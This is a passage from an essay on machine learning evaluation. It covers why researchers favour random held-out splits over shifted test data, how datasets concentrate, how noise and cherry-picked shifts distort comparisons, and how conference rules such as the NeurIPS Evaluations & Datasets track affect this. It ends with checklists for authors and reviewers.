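A paper can count in several rows. At least 33 of the 53 papers with shifted test data also reported an i.i.d. result, and 142 papers (73%) had no shifted data. Some of the shifts are fairly mild, such as training on texts about earthquakes and testing on texts about floods.

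Hutchinson and colleagues attribute the pattern to what researchers want to know. Researchers asking whether a new training method learns better than an old one can reasonably use i.i.d. data, but a hospital deciding whether to install a model needs results for patients like its own. Problems arise when developers use the researchers' evaluation methods to decide whether a model is suitable for the hospital.

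These percentages are now old, and the 2026 review by Dhar and colleagues does not update them, because it covers critiques of evaluation rather than ordinary papers that report an evaluation. The review suggests that some critiques have become rarer, since none of its 80 papers from 2022 to 2024 falls under the heading for shortcuts in test data, or under the one for claims that go beyond the task tested, where Linzen's paper belongs. But the review is a selection, so this is weak evidence that people stopped writing about either. Hupkes and colleagues found 619 experiments on generalisation, so plenty of such work exists, but they went looking for it, and their count doesn't measure its share of the field.

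### A few datasets get most of the use

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied which datasets researchers use, based on some 27,000 papers in the online catalogue Papers With Code. They measured concentration within each task by the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If a task has $n$ datasets, $x_i$ is the number of uses of dataset $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average, then, with a correction for small samples,

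$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lvert x_i - x_j \rvert}{2n(n-1)\,\bar{x}}$$

The coefficient is 0 if researchers use all of a task's datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. A task with five datasets used 60, 16, 12, 8 and 4 times has a coefficient of 0.60, which was the median in 2020. The coefficient had risen by about 0.11 since 2015, after adjustment for the size and age of each task, though it rose less in language research.

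Papers often borrowed datasets from other tasks even though researchers had made new ones for the task at hand. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use were made for that task, but 57.8% of dataset uses were of borrowed ones. Only about 7.5% of image generation papers used a dataset made for image generation. Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

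These figures show that publishing a better test is not enough to get people to use it. They don't measure reliance on random splits, because a field could in principle concentrate on a shifted test set.

### A new test has no earlier scores

An author who uses an established benchmark can copy the scores of earlier methods from other papers, but on a new test somebody has to produce those scores. The hospital team planned to try 20 settings and retrain the best one with five seeds, which is 25 training runs. Doing the same for ten earlier methods would take another 250. If the team saves money by tuning the earlier methods less, its own method will look better than it is.

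Older methods also have an advantage that no budget fully removes, because a new method may not be able to use the tricks that researchers have developed for a benchmark. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes how these tricks accumulate. On GLUE, for instance, researchers found that a model does better on two of the smaller tasks if it first trains on MNLI, and later entrants also trained on MNLI first.

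Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, use machine translation as a historical example. Researchers had proposed neural translation by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until the mid-2010s, helped by years of tuning and shared software. Neural systems also lacked data and computing power for most of that time, so it is hard to say how much of the delay benchmarks caused. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks eventually confirmed the neural systems' success.

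This obstacle is much smaller for finished models than for training methods. Anyone with access to ten language models can run all ten on a new set of questions without training anything, which may be one reason new tests for language models catch on quickly.

### What reviewers ask for

Dehghani and colleagues write that every machine learning researcher eventually gets a review complaining that the method was not tested on a certain dataset or is not the best on another. Authors learn to include the expected benchmarks in advance. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models and found that all of them used GLUE.

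That shows how standard GLUE had become, but not that reviewers were responsible. Authors may have chosen it because readers knew it, and papers that left it out may have received fewer citations. Neither Dehghani and colleagues nor Lotfi and colleagues counted how often reviewers make such requests.

The mechanism is still plausible. A reviewer short of time can check a familiar number in seconds, but has to work out what an unfamiliar test measures before judging it. Lotfi and colleagues cite the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images by trying to fool another. The paper did not claim better images than existing methods, and one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough for the conference. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. So the pressure exists, but it doesn't always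 decide whether a paper is accepted.

Some conference organisers have tried to reduce the pressure to beat the best published result. EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, told its reviewers in 2020 that failing to do so is not a valid reason to reject a paper.

### Lower scores and more noise

If a tumour detector scores 93% on slides from familiar hospitals and 70% on slides from a new one, the first number looks better in an abstract. An author who reports only the second may seem to have built a worse model than a rival who reports only the first, even if the models are identical.

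Noise is the more serious problem for anyone trying to show an improvement. Suppose two methods have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ between training runs, and one is better by $\delta$ points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. The standard deviations below are those that D'Amour and colleagues found for ImageNet and Koh and colleagues for the tumour slides.

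| Test | Standard deviation between runs | Runs per method to detect a gain of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 0.1 points | 1 |
| Heavily pixelated ImageNet images | 2.4 points | 23 |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 6.4 points | 161 |

Even 161 runs would establish the gain only at that hospital. A team that can do only three runs will usually have to report no clear difference, which is harder to publish than a clear half-point gain on a held-out split. The team could also leave out the error bars, as most of the papers in Hutchinson and colleagues' sample did.

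### Building tests costs more and earns less credit

The GSM1k team wrote and checked 2,108 arithmetic problems and kept 1,205, whereas a random split of an existing dataset takes one line of code. According to Koch and colleagues, large datasets are too expensive for many poorer institutions, and some datasets require data that few people have, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars.

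Researchers also get less reward for building a shifted test set. Hutchinson and colleagues noticed very few papers whose only contribution was a new dataset for an existing task, such as a shifted test set. They suspect that reviewers prefer a new model, task or metric. Their sample contains only published papers, so they can't tell whether reviewers rejected such work or researchers rarely submitted it.

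Documenting a dataset adds to the author's work, but it also helps later users judge what a test can show. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has a separate track for papers on datasets and evaluation. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, tell authors to describe each dataset in a machine-readable format called Croissant, with fields for matters such as known biases and intended uses. They say that reviewers will see a flag on any submission without the required information.

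### Choosing a shift after seeing the results

There is usually only one held-out split, but researchers who test on shifted data must choose among countless possible shifts. Dehghani and colleagues show how much such a choice can matter with SuperGLUE, which has eight language tasks. Using the scores of more than 55 models, they recomputed the ranking for each of the 70 ways to choose four of the tasks. The result was six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

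They also compared ten variants of the transformer, the network design behind most language models:

| Tasks counted | Winner |
|---|---|
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | Universal Transformer |
| Deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | Mixture of experts |
| Yes/no questions and a small inference task (BoolQ and CB) | Adaptive softmax |
| All eight | Switch Transformer |

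Some of these changes may be noise, since the count of winners does not account for variation between training runs. The choice of tasks did not make weak designs look strong, since three of the ten failed to reach the top five in any of the combinations listed. The freedom to choose tasks matters most when methods perform similarly, and researchers usually compare methods that do.

An author can exploit this freedom while reporting only correct numbers. Suppose a new method and a baseline are equally good on average, but their difference varies from one shift to another with a standard deviation of 3 points. The author tries eight shifts and reports only the three most favourable. The new method has an 86% chance of beating the baseline on at least three of the eight, and its average gain on the best three will be about 2.7 points.

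Something like this may already be happening in research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Dehghani and colleagues found that the field has popular datasets but no standard way to split or score them. Some papers hold out a random part of the data, and others hold out a later period. In one comparison, the same methods ranked differently when the metric changed.

### Tests that readers cannot repeat

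Readers of a paper with a private test have to trust whoever runs the test, and the publication rules favour openness. NeurIPS (2026) lets authors keep a test set private, but says the paper's main contribution should be the part they release. Authors may restrict access to data for the public good, for example to protect patients, but not simply to keep control of it.

These rules make results checkable and prevent authors from asking for credit for data nobody else can use. They also make it harder to keep a test new. By Sculley and colleagues' rule of thumb, a test counts as leaked once someone shares it online, and NeurIPS requires authors to share it online before the final version of the paper appears. The rules permit a workable compromise, which is to release a public test set collected in the same way as the private one. Readers can then inspect the kind of question asked and check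 the scoring, but they can't check the private result.

### What a fixed split does well

There are good reasons for the norm. Shared benchmarks spare most researchers the cost of data. According to Koch and colleagues, they also provide a single agreed measure, which makes it easy to see whether a new method is an improvement, and they let researchers judge progress without waiting for slower methods such as peer review. Lotfi and colleagues, though critical of benchmark culture, also credit shared data, code and challenges with speeding up the field.

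A fixed split, such as the official ImageNet test images, also stops authors from quietly choosing easier test data. Recommender research shows what can happen without one. Recht and colleagues rebuilt test sets and found that the ranking on such a split often holds on new data of a similar kind, so results on it are still useful.

But almost all of these benefits come from the split being fixed and shared, not from it being random. An official test set of images from new cameras is just as easy to download, and it limits the author just as much. A random split adds an exact statistical guarantee for one distribution, and it spares authors from deciding which differences matter. Somebody has to make that decision for a shifted split, but only once for everyone.

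### Official shifted splits

WILDS is the clearest attempt to do this. Koh and colleagues fixed the training, validation and test domains for ten datasets, so authors can compare their methods on shifts they did not choose. WILDS also includes validation data from new domains, which VQA-CP lacked.

Fixing the test data has not made all results comparable. The two published results for ordinary training on the tumour slides differ by 24 points, probably because the training set-ups differed. A benchmark also has to fix the training set-up or list results obtained under different rules separately.

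A shared shifted split can also become less informative with repeated use. If hundreds of teams tune their methods to the same five hospitals, their results there will become less and less predictive of performance at a sixth. Several official splits with different kinds of shift would slow this down, and the organisers could replace the oldest from time to time.

### GenBench and BabyLM

GenBench, the project behind Hupkes and colleagues' taxonomy, offers a card on which authors mark the kind of shift they tested, but it doesn't prescribe a test. Its organisers held workshops in 2023 and 2024 to collect new tests. The card makes it easier to notice when a paper claims general robustness after testing one artificial shift. But the card is voluntary, so it mainly reaches people who already care about the problem.

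The BabyLM challenge addresses Linzen's other complaint, that leaderboards compare models trained on very different amounts of text. Alex Warstadt and colleagues launched it in 2023 with fixed, child-sized training corpora of 10 million and 100 million words, and more than 30 teams took part. The best entries improved the network design and outperformed some models trained on trillions of words on the challenge's tests. Many teams tried presenting easier text first, but this mostly failed. Such a result is hard to get from a leaderboard where the amount of training data also varies.

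The challenge at first limited data but not computation, and after the second round, in 2024, the organisers found that entries trained with more computation tended to score higher. In 2025 they limited how much text a model could process in training, including repeats. The challenge tested grammar with controlled sentence pairs, but it also still used tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, for which teams fine-tuned their models on the usual training data.

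### The NeurIPS track and conference checklists

NeurIPS opened a datasets and benchmarks track in 2021 to give this work a respected venue. AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) reports that Koch and colleagues' study won an early best paper award there. NeurIPS (2025) described the track as "continuously growing".

In 2026 NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations & Datasets. It now treats evaluation as a subject of study in its own right, so a paper can qualify by showing when an existing benchmark fails, without offering a new one (NeurIPS, 2026). Negative results are welcome. In its reviewer guidelines, NeurIPS says of benchmark papers that "Beating a baseline is not required", and it says the same of papers on metrics. But a dataset alone is no longer enough. In its call for papers, NeurIPS asks authors to state what claims their work supports, under what assumptions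 and with what limits. Accepted papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers.

Under these rules, people who build tests no longer face low credit or the demand for a better score. The rules do little about papers that propose new methods. If a paper's main contribution is a better network design, the organisers send it to the main track, even if it includes new evaluations. Its author has the same incentives as before when deciding whether to report a shifted test.

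Koch and colleagues foresaw that rewarding people for building tests may also add to a supply that others ignore. When they wrote, most research communities created more datasets than they borrowed but used the borrowed ones more. They recommend funding dataset work at less wealthy institutions, which would broaden who builds the tests but would not by itself make anyone use them. The first decisions under the 2026 rules came out in September, so it is too early to know whether they have changed what other papers report.

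Conference checklists reach authors of every kind of paper. Dhar and colleagues compared two of them with the 22 concerns in their review. The checklist of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) touches on eight, and that of NeurIPS on six. Both have items on the details of the split between training and test data, but neither has one on whether the test data contain shortcuts or whether the test measures the intended ability. An author can therefore complete either checklist truthfully after testing only on a random split. Adding a question such as "On what data does your main claim depend, and did you test on it?" would take almost no effort, though authors might answer it as briefly as they answer the others.

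### Protected venues

Lotfi and colleagues want to change how conferences choose papers. They base their argument on exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose later serves another. For example, jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the ear. Ideas can also find new uses, but only if they survive long enough. A field that selects papers mainly by benchmark scores may lose ideas that would have become useful later.

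They propose several remedies:

- A conference could rank submissions separately by novelty and by benchmark results, and accept the best from each list.
- Among submissions of nearly equal quality, it could choose partly at random, as some research funders already do.
- Protected venues could publish work that existing benchmarks cannot yet judge. Such work would still have to be rigorous, and would get support for a limited time, after which someone would check what came of it.

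Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ideas a field has lost, and compare their case to protecting species whose future value nobody knows. The comparison is reasonable, but their historical examples are weak evidence because each of those ideas eventually succeeded under the system they criticise. They do not report a trial of separate rankings. A conference could easily run one by recording both rankings for a year and, five years later, comparing how other researchers had used the papers.

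The argument applies to new ways of testing, which face the same early disadvantage as new methods. It doesn't favour a shifted test set over a held-out split, because both are benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues think the need is greatest in research on whether AI is safe and aligned with human values, where people do not yet agree on what a good score would mean. Protected venues would suit early work there. A team claiming that its tumour detector works at new hospitals doesn't need that protection, because it already knows what to measure.

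### A checklist for authors

1. Write down where the model should work before choosing the test data. If the claim covers only the source of the training data, a held-out split is enough.
2. Report the held-out score and the shifted score for the same trained model.
3. Use an official shifted split if a suitable one exists. Otherwise, explain the choice of shift and list every shift tried, including the unfavourable ones.
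4. Give the baselines the same tuning effort, and publish each model's predictions so that the next author doesn't have to repeat the work.
5. State which data guided model selection, how many models were scored on the test set, and how many independent domains or tasks it contains.
6. Release the test, or release a public sample collected in the same way and explain how others can submit a model to the private part.

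### A checklist for reviewers

1. Compare the claim with the test data. Ask for a narrower claim or a further test if they don't match.
2. When requesting another benchmark, say which claim it would check. "Everyone uses it" is not a reason, and the authors may not be able to afford it.
3. Judge a shifted score against baselines on the same test, not against held-out scores from other papers.
4. Ask who chose the shift, and whether they had already seen results on it.
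5. Check that the gain is larger than the variation between training runs and between domains.
6. Do not mark a paper down for reporting a failure that a held-out split would have hidden.
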